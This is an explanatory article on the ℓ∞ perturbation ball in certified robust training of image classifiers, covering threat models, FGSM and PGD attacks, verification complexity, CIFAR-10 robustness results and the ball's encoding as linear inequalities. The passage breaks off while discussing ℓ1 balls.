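# The ℓ∞ perturbation ball in certified robust training and its encoding as linear constraints

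## What the perturbation ball is and what a certificate proves

The ℓ∞ perturbation ball around an image is the set of all images that differ from it by at most a fixed amount ε in every pixel value. Much of the research on protecting image classifiers against small malicious changes uses this set to define what an attacker can do. Certified robust training is the branch of that research that aims to produce a classifier whose answer on a given image provably stays the same everywhere in the ball. The ball is a box that two linear inequalities per pixel value describe exactly, so optimisation software can work with it directly.

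### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers and f(x) a list of ten. (The literature often calls each of the 3,072 numbers a pixel.)

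The classifiers in question are neural networks that alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, then replaces a negative number by zero and leaves a positive one alone. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write a network with k layers, counting the input as the first, as

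z₁ = x,  ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ,  zᵢ = max(ẑᵢ, 0) for i ≥ 2,

where the last vector ẑₖ holds the class scores. The symbol θ stands for all the weights W and constants b together. Convolutional layers, the usual kind for images, fit the same description. As Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out, a convolution is a linear layer in which many weights are zero and others share a value. For a fixed pattern of ReLUs that are on (positive input) and off, the whole network collapses into a single linear function of x. Nearly all the difficulty described below comes from not knowing the pattern.

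Such networks classify ordinary images accurately but can fail on altered ones. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has modified, often only slightly, to change the class the model assigns to it. A Locus Lab tutorial on Wong and Kolter's work gives the example of ResNet18, a network that classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, including a photograph of a frog. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range, because image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes twenty small steps that each increase the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The altered photograph still looks like the same frog. On a batch of 50 images, the attack raises the loss from 0.23 to more than 11 and reduces accuracy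 from 94% to zero. Over the whole dataset, accuracy drops from 95% to zero.

### Norms, balls and threat models

To say that a change is small one needs a way to measure it, and a norm is such a measure. Let δ = x' − x be the difference between the altered image and the original. Three norms are common:

- ℓ1: the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …
- ℓ2: the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)
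- ℓ∞, the max norm: the largest single change, max |δᵢ|

The ball of radius ε around x contains every x' for which the chosen norm of δ = x' − x is at most ε. For an image with only two pixels, which is a point in the plane, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners directly above, below, left and right of x, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes. An attacker under the ℓ∞ norm can change each pixel by up to ε regardless of the other, whereas under the ℓ1 norm the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε.

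For the same ε, the diamond (ℓ1) lies inside the disc (ℓ2), and the disc lies inside the square (ℓ∞). The differences are modest in two dimensions but grow with the number of pixels. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image is about 1.74 from the centre in the ℓ2 norm and about 96 in the ℓ1 norm. The size of a ball therefore depends on the norm as well as the radius.

The norm and the radius are part of a threat model, which states what an attacker is allowed to do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model typically covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In certified training, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows the network completely, and can submit any x' in the ball. Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model because nobody can refute a claim of robustness without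 one. Once it is stated, we may still learn something useful about the network from an attack that uses inputs outside the ball, but such an attack does not break the defence.

### Local robustness and the margin

A network is locally robust at an image x with true class y if y has the highest score at every point of the ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state this as

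for every x' in B(x, ε):  argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x') = y,

where B(x, ε) is the ℓ∞ ball and argmax picks out the class with the highest score. It is more convenient to work with the margin, the score of the true class minus the score of another class j:

mⱼ(x') = f_y(x') − fⱼ(x').

The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin, over all points of the ball and all wrong classes, is above zero. With ten classes, this means nine minimisation problems per image. Conventions differ slightly for ties, where the margin is exactly zero, but the difference doesn't matter here. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead search for a point of the ball at which some wrong class wins. If there is provably no such point, the network is robust at x.

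A certificate is a proof that the smallest margin is positive, usually in the form of a provable lower bound that is above zero. It holds however an attacker searches, because the ball contains no misclassified image. Sampling cannot replace such a proof. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs, which a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

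The proof holds for one network, one image and one radius. It also requires the true class y, which is unknown for new images once the network is deployed. For these images, Wong and Kolter suggest running the same check with the predicted class in place of y. If the check succeeds, every image within ε of the new one gets the same prediction, so the new image cannot have been made by changing, by at most ε, an image that the network classifies differently. The shared prediction may still be wrong. The system flags any image that fails the check, including some harmless ones.

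### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move first. Their objective is

min over θ of E( max over x' in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x', y) ),

where L is the loss and E the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, to find the worst image in the ball. The outer minimisation is the defender's, to choose weights for which even the worst image does little damage. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no allowed attack on that image succeeds.

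The trouble is that nobody can afford to compute the inner maximum exactly, so training has to use an estimate. An attack such as PGD returns one point x_adv of the ball, and the loss there can only be equal to or below the maximum. A certificate errs in the other direction:

L(x_adv) ≤ max L over the ball ≤ L_cert.

The upper bound L_cert comes from the margins. For the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the loss depends on the scores only through the margins:

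L = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)), with the sum over all wrong classes j.

The loss goes up whenever a margin goes down, so putting a guaranteed lower bound on each margin into the formula gives an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball. Suppose there are two classes, the attack finds a point with margin 0.5, and the certificate method guarantees only that the margin never falls below −0.3. The worst loss then lies between 0.47 and 0.85, and we still don't know whether the network is robust at this image.

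Tjeng and colleagues use this distinction to classify training methods. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training minimises an upper bound. A small lower bound does not prove robustness, because a better attack may find a worse point, and NIST describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. A small enough upper bound does prove it. But if the upper bound is slack, lying far above the true worst case, training uses the network's capacity to guard against losses that no allowed perturbation can cause, and accuracy on ordinary images suffers.

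### Complete and incomplete verifiers

After training, a program called a verifier checks the network one image at a time. Tjeng and colleagues explain the two kinds of verifier using the set of all score vectors that the network can produce from inputs in the ball. A complete verifier analyzes that set exactly and, given enough time, returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier analyzes a larger, simpler set that contains it. If no point in the larger set gives a wrong class the highest score, then no point in the true set does either, and the proof is valid. If some point does, it may be one that no input in the ball can produce, so the verifier can't tell whether the network is robust.

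In a small example, the Locus Lab tutorial trains a network with 100 hidden units on twelve points in the plane, draws the square ℓ∞ ball around each, and runs an incomplete verifier based on linear programming. The verifier certifies eight points. Three of the other four squares cross the line where the predicted class changes, so no valid proof exists for them. The fourth square visibly stays on the correct side, but the verifier still fails to certify its point.

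In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some images undecided. A longer limit lets it decide more of them, though perhaps fewer than one would expect. Kaulen and colleagues ran a leading complete verifier with limits of 1,000 and 100 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and their comparison of training methods came out the same. For one method at radius 2/255, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

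### Why exact verification is hard

Verifying a ReLU network exactly requires deciding whether a counterexample exists, which is an NP-complete problem. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Guy Katz and colleagues proposed this result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange found and repaired flaws in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

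Their argument that the problem is no harder than NP also shows what makes it hard. Once we guess whether each ReLU is on or off, the network becomes linear. The remaining problem is a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of possible guesses, since thirty ReLUs already allow about a billion patterns. Only unstable ReLUs, those whose input can be either negative or positive within the ball, need a guess, because every other ReLU is linear there. Tjeng and colleagues credit much of their success on larger networks to the many ReLUs that were stable.

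Sälzer and Lange prove the other half by translating logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input, and ReLUs compute whether each clause of the formula holds. Two more ReLUs per input compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring this output to be zero restricts x to those two values. An input that meets this requirement and makes every clause hold is a solution of the formula, and finding such solutions is a classic NP-complete problem.

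*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output, over any full-dimensional region with flat sides. The ℓ∞ ball is such a region, so checking the sign of one margin over it is already hard. A certificate must prove that no counterexample exists, and Bollig shows that questions of this kind are coNP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof of robustness may have no short form.

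These results concern the worst case, and exact verifiers do settle many real instances. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a hundred training passes with nine wrong classes per image would require 45 million exact minimisations, and every weight update makes the earlier answers obsolete. For this reason, Wong and Kolter judged exact solvers too computationally demanding to build into training. Certified training instead needs a bound that is quick to compute and that gradient methods can improve by adjusting the weights.

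### Clean and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the ball. Many papers also report accuracy under a strong attack, which, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, can never be below certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between these two. The ResNet18 in the frog example has zero attack accuracy at 8/255, so its certified accuracy must also be zero.

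Networks trained for certification do much better at that radius but are less accurate on ordinary images. One of the best CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen and colleagues report has a clean accuracy of 54.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.3% at 8/255. It classifies about 5,400 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for about 3,500 of those. For the other 1,900, either an attack exists or the verifier ran out of time. At the smaller radius of 2/255, a comparable network has a clean accuracy of 79.9% and a certified accuracy of 64.5%.

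Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, the results were worse. The highest certified accuracies at 8/255 are above these figures and come from Lipschitz-based methods, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). These methods limit how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes.

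## Why robust training adopted the max norm: the fast gradient sign method and PGD

The search for the first adversarial examples used the ℓ2 norm rather than the max norm. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and looked for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 length that makes a network assign a chosen wrong class to x + r, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. Since this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong class, and adjusted the weight until the network predicted the chosen class. Each image required many runs of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm.

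The search succeeded on every image tested, usually with changes that are hard to see. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, one small network with a test error of 1.64% misclassified all its training images after changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits almost unreadable, yet about half of the noisy digits were still classified correctly.

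A root mean square of 0.058 over 784 pixels is an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. An attacker limited to that length can spread tiny changes over the whole image or turn only two pixels completely from black to white. The ℓ2 formulation sets no separate limit on each pixel. A per-pixel limit came a year later, based on an argument about how computers store images.

### The worst case of a linear function

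Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. If the classes are well separated, they argue, a classifier should assign the same class to x and x' when the camera or file format would discard the difference between them. Rounding acts on each pixel value separately, so the limit does too. Each entry of x' − x must be at most a small ε in absolute value, which places x' in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x.

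They then ask how much such a change can do to a linear function w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Write x' = x + δ, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Then

w·x' = w·x + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

The choice of δ₁ places no restriction on δ₂ or any other entry, so the attacker can maximise each term by itself. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε if wᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if wᵢ is negative. Either way it equals ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the terms gives

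max of w·x' over the ball = w·x + ε‖w‖₁, reached at x' = x + ε sign(w),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and sign replaces each entry by +1, −1 or 0. The minimum is w·x − ε‖w‖₁, at x − ε sign(w). For w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the attacker raises the first and third inputs by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.1, and gains 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

If the average absolute weight is m, the gain is εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels n even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The table shows the gain for ε = 8/255 when every weight has absolute value 0.01. The last column gives the typical effect (one standard deviation) of randomly raising or lowering each pixel by ε.

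| Input | Values n | Worst-case change in w·x | Typical random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels | 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

Random changes mostly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of n. On a CIFAR-10 image, the worst case is about 55 times the typical random effect, whatever size the weights share. The absolute numbers in the table depend on that size, and a real network with more inputs may well have smaller weights.

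### The fast gradient sign method

A network's loss is not linear in the image, but near x it is approximately so:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises with each pixel value. Putting g in the place of w gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, gives g in one forward and one backward pass, which takes far less computation than a series of L-BFGS runs. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each entry of g, so a pixel with almost no influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one.

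In the best-known example, reproduced in Urban's *Machine Learning Interpretability and Verification*, GoogLeNet classifies a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, the photograph looks the same, but the network classifies it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger radius of 0.25, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

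For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes y = ±1, the method is exact. The score is w·x + b, and the smallest value of y(w·x' + b) over the ball is

y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁.

Training on this worst case therefore only requires subtracting ε‖w‖₁ before computing the loss, with no search. For a linear model, the attack's lower bound on the worst-case loss equals the certificate's upper bound, so adversarial training and certified training are the same procedure. They differ once a network has ReLUs. Linear classifiers can still be vulnerable to attack. A logistic regression model that separates threes from sevens with 1.6% error misclassifies 99% of them under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

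Because FGSM takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it during training. They minimised the average of the losses on each ordinary image and its FGSM version, recomputing the attack as the weights changed. This cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise that moved each pixel by +ε or −ε, and the error was still 86.2%, as the last column of the table would suggest.

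They also concluded more broadly that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, an explanation that has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines leading away from an image and found that they switch between linear pieces significantly more often in the FGSM direction than in random directions. An FGSM example that fools the network is still a valid counterexample, but a single linear approximation can miss the worst point of the ball.

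### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each one, as in the PGD attack on the frog photograph. Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack and the core of adversarial training. It works as follows:

1. Start at a random point of the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add a step α to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
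4. Reset any value above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε, and any value below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε.
5. Reset any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end of that range.
6. Go back to the second step until the planned number of steps is complete.

As a formula, with Π for the resetting,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Π is a projection, meaning it returns the nearest allowed image. Finding the nearest point in most sets requires solving a separate optimisation problem, but for a box it is enough to clip each coordinate separately, again because the limit on one pixel does not depend on the others.

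With ε = 8, an attacker can change a pixel with the value 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to any value from 92 to 108. Suppose PGD's random start puts the pixel at 105, the step size α is 2, and the gradient is positive. The first step moves the pixel to 107, and the second moves it to 109, which is clipped to 108. If changes in the other pixels have meanwhile switched some ReLUs on or off, the gradient may change sign, and the next step then moves the pixel back to 106. FGSM can't make that correction because it uses a single gradient to move every pixel to the edge of its interval. A dark pixel with the value 3 can only range from 0 to 11, because PGD also clips values to the scale from 0 to 255.

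PGD does not require sign steps, but Mądry and colleagues say they used them because the step size is then simpler to choose. With step size α = 2 and radius ε = 8, every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly 2 before clipping, and four steps in one direction take it from the centre of the ball to the edge. With ordinary gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient, which varies widely between images and networks.

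To test whether PGD gets close to the worst point in the ball, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image. The runs ended at many points far apart, but with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment tested only one kind of search, so isolated worse points could still exist, and exact solvers have since found attacks that PGD misses.

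Adversarial training with PGD runs the attack against the current network for each batch of images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst-case perturbation, but only if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. ReLU networks are not smooth, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the exact maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

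The CIFAR-10 network of 2017, trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Network size also mattered, since some small MNIST networks trained against PGD learned nothing and gave the same answer for every image.

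Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial training only defeats known attacks. They used Reluplex, an exact solver, to find the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, once after ordinary training and once after adversarial training. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both versions, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Adversarial training therefore did move the nearest adversarial examples farther away, at least for a network this small.

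Training against FGSM alone takes much less computation but is unreliable. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii the network adapts to the narrow set of images FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. The same problem, now called catastrophic overfitting, persists in fast adversarial training, which tries to avoid computing many attack steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs until its designers added a safeguard.

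### Which reasons for the norm hold up

The storage argument supports a limit per pixel, but not the radii in use. The radius of 0.007 used for GoogLeNet corresponds to one step of 8-bit storage on that network's input scale, but the usual CIFAR-10 radius is eight steps, and an image file preserves a change of that size. For MNIST, a radius of 0.25 is about 64 steps, which Goodfellow and colleagues justify separately on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white, so a classifier should tolerate large changes in the shade of grey. The storage argument also concerns what a sensible classifier ignores rather than what an attacker can change, since someone who uploads an image file can set each pixel to any of 256 values.

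Perceptual similarity is the reason most relevant to attackers, who may want their changes to go unnoticed. Mądry and colleagues say that the allowed set should capture this similarity. They describe the ℓ∞ ball as a natural notion that others had already studied, and leave more comprehensive measures to future research. Changes within a small enough ℓ∞ radius are hard to see, but so were the small ℓ2 changes of 2013, so invisibility isn't a reason to prefer either norm. It also doesn't determine the radius, except by ruling out very large values. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change pixels by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. Even within a small radius, an attack can occasionally change what a person sees, and many harmless-looking changes, such as a slight shift of the whole image, fall outside the ball.

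Easy projection is a modest advantage of the ℓ∞ ball. An attacker can return to an ℓ2 ball by multiplying the whole change δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which is hardly more work than clipping. The ℓ1 ball requires a short search for the amount by which to shrink the entries. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, and its intersection with the pixel range from 0 to 1 is also a box, so clipping to each in turn gives the exact nearest point. With an ℓ2 ball, rescaling and then clipping gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one.

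The worst case also has a closed form for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, so either would have supported fast attacks. Over an ℓ2 ball, the maximum of w·x' is w·x + ε‖w‖₂, reached by moving along w. Over an ℓ1 ball, it is w·x + ε max|wᵢ|, reached by applying the whole perturbation to the pixel with the largest absolute weight. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists a one-step attack that divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, alongside the sign version.

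The computational advantage of ℓ∞ was clearer in verification. The original Reluplex program could handle only this norm. To measure ℓ1 distances, Carlini, Katz and colleagues had to express each absolute value through a ReLU, as |v| = ReLU(2v) − v, which added 784 ReLUs for an MNIST image. The ℓ1 searches also started from larger distances and needed more rounds. On the ordinary network, the solver finished 38 of 90 searches under ℓ∞ and 6 of 90 under ℓ1; on the adversarially trained one, it finished 81 under ℓ∞ and 64 under ℓ1. The ℓ∞ limits add no ReLUs, and applying w·x ± ε‖w‖₁ to each row of first-layer weights gives the exact lowest and highest input of every ReLU in that layer.

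Convention is another reason for using the max norm. Carlini, Katz and colleagues say that choosing the right measure of closeness is difficult and that finding better measures is an important direction of research, but they chose ℓ∞ and ℓ1 "for consistency with prior work". Nearly everyone else had used norms of this family, including every defence at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Consistency is a reasonable motive, since defences tested on different sets of attacks are hard to compare, but it has nothing to do with what attackers do. Convention also keeps particular numbers in use. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, defaults to a radius of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, the same pair that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still includes FGSM among its tests, although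 stronger attacks in the same tables make it redundant as a measure of the worst case.

On this evidence, researchers wanted a small set of changes around each image because they were concerned about attackers, but their choice of a box for that set, and so often of 8/255 as its radius on CIFAR-10, had more to do with computation and habit.

### Robustness at 8/255 in 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls ℓ∞ with radius 8/255 the most common case for CIFAR images. The usual test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD. The public leaderboard RobustBench collects the scores. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 models on its CIFAR-10 list for this radius, against 20 for the ℓ2 norm.

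Progress since 2017 has been substantial but slow. That year's 45.8% was measured with PGD, which is usually a weaker test than AutoAttack. A 2019 model used as an example on the RobustBench software page reaches 59.53% under AutoAttack, and by 2023 the record was 71.07%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it to about 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is a wide residual network modified with MeanSparse, which dampens small variations in its internal features. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. None of the 98 models is from later than 2024.

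These scores come from very large networks. With the much smaller ResNet-18, the safeguarded fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack. Only a PGD-based method does better in the paper's comparison, and it requires several times as much computation.

Scaling alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated. The curves level off near 90% accuracy. People scored roughly the same on the attacked images in a small test, because some of those images no longer fit their original labels. Reaching that level by scaling would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

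A better attack can still lower such scores. The recent defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" did well under AutoAttack, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) presented a stronger attack tailored to it and showed that the original test had overstated its robustness. The MeanSparse network's 75.28% is more than twice the 35.3% certified accuracy from the previous section, but it has not been proved.

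## Writing the ball as linear inequalities

To prove a network robust at an image, a verifier passes the ball to a solver, a program that minimises or maximises a function subject to constraints. The solvers most common in verification take linear constraints. The ball's definition limits the largest of many absolute values, which is not a linear constraint, but two short steps turn it into linear inequalities.

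### Two inequalities per pixel

The first step removes the maximum. By definition,

‖x' − x‖∞ = max |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| over all pixels i.

The largest of these n numbers is at most ε exactly when all of them are, so the condition on the maximum is equivalent to the n separate conditions |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε.

The second step removes the absolute value. |d| is the larger of d and −d, so |d| ≤ ε holds exactly when d ≤ ε and −d ≤ ε. With d = x'ᵢ − xᵢ, this gives

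x'ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε and x'ᵢ ≥ xᵢ − ε for every i.

The image x and the radius ε are fixed, so the only unknowns are the pixel values of x', and each inequality contains just one of them.

Textbooks usually write such a system as Ax' ≤ b. For the ball,

A = [ I ; −I ],  b = [ x + εe ; −x + εe ],

where the semicolon places one block above the other, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and e is a vector of n ones. Row i of I selects x'ᵢ. The minus signs in the lower half turn x'ᵢ ≥ xᵢ − ε into −x'ᵢ ≤ −xᵢ + ε, so that all the inequalities point the same way.

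The system has 2n inequalities, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Listing the box's corners would describe the same set, but there are 2ⁿ of them, about 10²³⁶ for MNIST and 10⁹²⁵ for CIFAR-10.

Both steps are exact, so a point is in the ball if and only if it satisfies all 2n inequalities. If a verifier fails to certify a robust image, the cause must be an approximation made later, usually in how the verifier handles the ReLUs.

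The ball contains images that image files cannot store. At radius 8/255, a file can store at most 17 of the values in each pixel's interval, whereas x'ᵢ may take any value in it. A proof for the ball covers every storable image in it, but a solver's counterexample may have fractional colour values, and rounding them could restore the correct class.

### Valid pixel values and normalised inputs

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Tjeng and colleagues therefore search only the part of the ball that lies in this range. Each pixel now has two lower limits and two upper limits, and only the stricter of each pair matters:

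max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

The clipped box still needs only 2n inequalities, although its sides may differ in length and x may no longer be at its centre. It always contains x because the original pixel values are valid.

Clipping matters most for MNIST, where nearly all pixels are close to black or white. The formula for linear functions from the previous section adapts easily. If cᵢ is the middle of the clipped interval and rᵢ is half its length, then w·x' ranges over

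w·c ± (r₁|w₁| + r₂|w₂| + … + rₙ|wₙ|).

If every pixel is fully black or white, each rᵢ is ε/2, and the range of any linear function is half as wide as without clipping.

A certificate is still valid if the pixel range is left out, because a proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one. But the omission can make the verifier fail to certify a robust image, or return a counterexample with negative brightness. The Locus Lab tutorial clips the images in its attack to the valid range, but its linear program code constrains the input only with the ball's inequalities, `z1 <= x+epsilon` and `z1 >= x-epsilon`.

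Many networks do not take raw pixel values. The software first normalises each colour channel by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Applying the same operation to both ends of the interval gives the limits for the normalised value v:

(max(0, xᵢ − ε) − μ)/σ ≤ v ≤ (min(1, xᵢ + ε) − μ)/σ.

Subtracting the mean μ shifts the interval without changing its length, but dividing by the standard deviation σ changes the radius from ε to ε/σ. For a channel with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, the valid range becomes −2 to 2 and a radius of 8/255 becomes 32/255. If the three channels have different standard deviations, the radius differs between channels, so the set is no longer an ℓ∞ ball in the normalised values. It is still a box and needs no more inequalities than before.

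It is easy to forget this conversion, and doing so makes a network look more robust than it is. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 8/255 on the normalised values is only 2/255 on the original ones, which is a far easier test. One safeguard is to treat the normalisation as part of the network. Because it is linear, it can be merged into the first layer by dividing the weights by σ and adjusting the constants. The ball then keeps the same radius for every pixel.

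### Why bounds take less work than general constraints

An inequality with a single variable, such as x'ᵢ ≤ 0.6, is a bound. A general constraint, such as the equation that computes a hidden unit from the pixels, links several variables. All 2n inequalities of the ball are bounds, which solvers handle separately from general constraints.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, shows what this saves. Saunders (2019), in *The Primal Simplex Method*, writes the problem as the minimisation of a linear function of the variables v subject to

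Av = b and l ≤ v ≤ u.

Here A has one row per general constraint, and l and u hold the bounds. Adding a slack variable, which measures the gap between the two sides, turns an inequality into an equation. If A has m rows, the algorithm fixes all but m of the variables, most of them at one of their bounds, and solves the m equations for the rest. It then moves one fixed variable in a direction that improves the objective until some variable reaches a bound. Usually it then fixes a different variable instead and repeats the process.

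The equations in each round involve an m by m matrix, where m is the number of general constraints, so bounds do not enlarge it. A linear program for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has about 300 general constraints, so the matrix is roughly 300 by 300. If the user also enters the ball's 6,144 inequalities as general constraints, m rises to more than 6,400.

If a pixel moves from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε before any other variable reaches a bound, the matrix does not change. Maximising a linear function w·x' over the ball alone requires only such moves. The algorithm sets each pixel to xᵢ + ε if wᵢ is positive and xᵢ − ε if wᵢ is negative, which gives the same corner as the fast gradient sign method.

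On a forum for the Gurobi solver, a user had written two constraints to keep a variable between −15 and −1. Achterberg (2018), in *Lower and upper bound to a constraint*, replied that the easiest way is to set the lower and upper bounds when creating the variable. Using constraints instead may make little difference, because modern solvers generally convert constraints on a single variable to bounds before they start. The distinction between bounds and constraints matters more for norms that cannot be written as bounds.

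The encoding is exact, but as Gurobi's *Variables and Constraints and Objectives* notes, the solver's arithmetic is not. Saunders gives typical feasibility tolerances, the amounts by which a solution may exceed a bound, as 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Even the largest is about 0.003% of a radius of 8/255. Such errors matter mainly when the smallest margin is extremely close to zero.

### Encoding the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls

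The ℓ1 ball also has flat sides, so linear inequalities can describe it exactly. The difficulty is their number. With δ = x' − x, the condition |δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ ε means that the sum must stay below ε for every choice of signs:

±δ₁ ± δ₂ ± … ± δₙ ≤ ε.

For two pixels this gives four inequalities, one for each side of the diamond, and for n pixels it gives 2ⁿ. The ℓ1 ball has only 2n corners, whereas the ℓ∞ ball has 2n sides and 2ⁿ corners.

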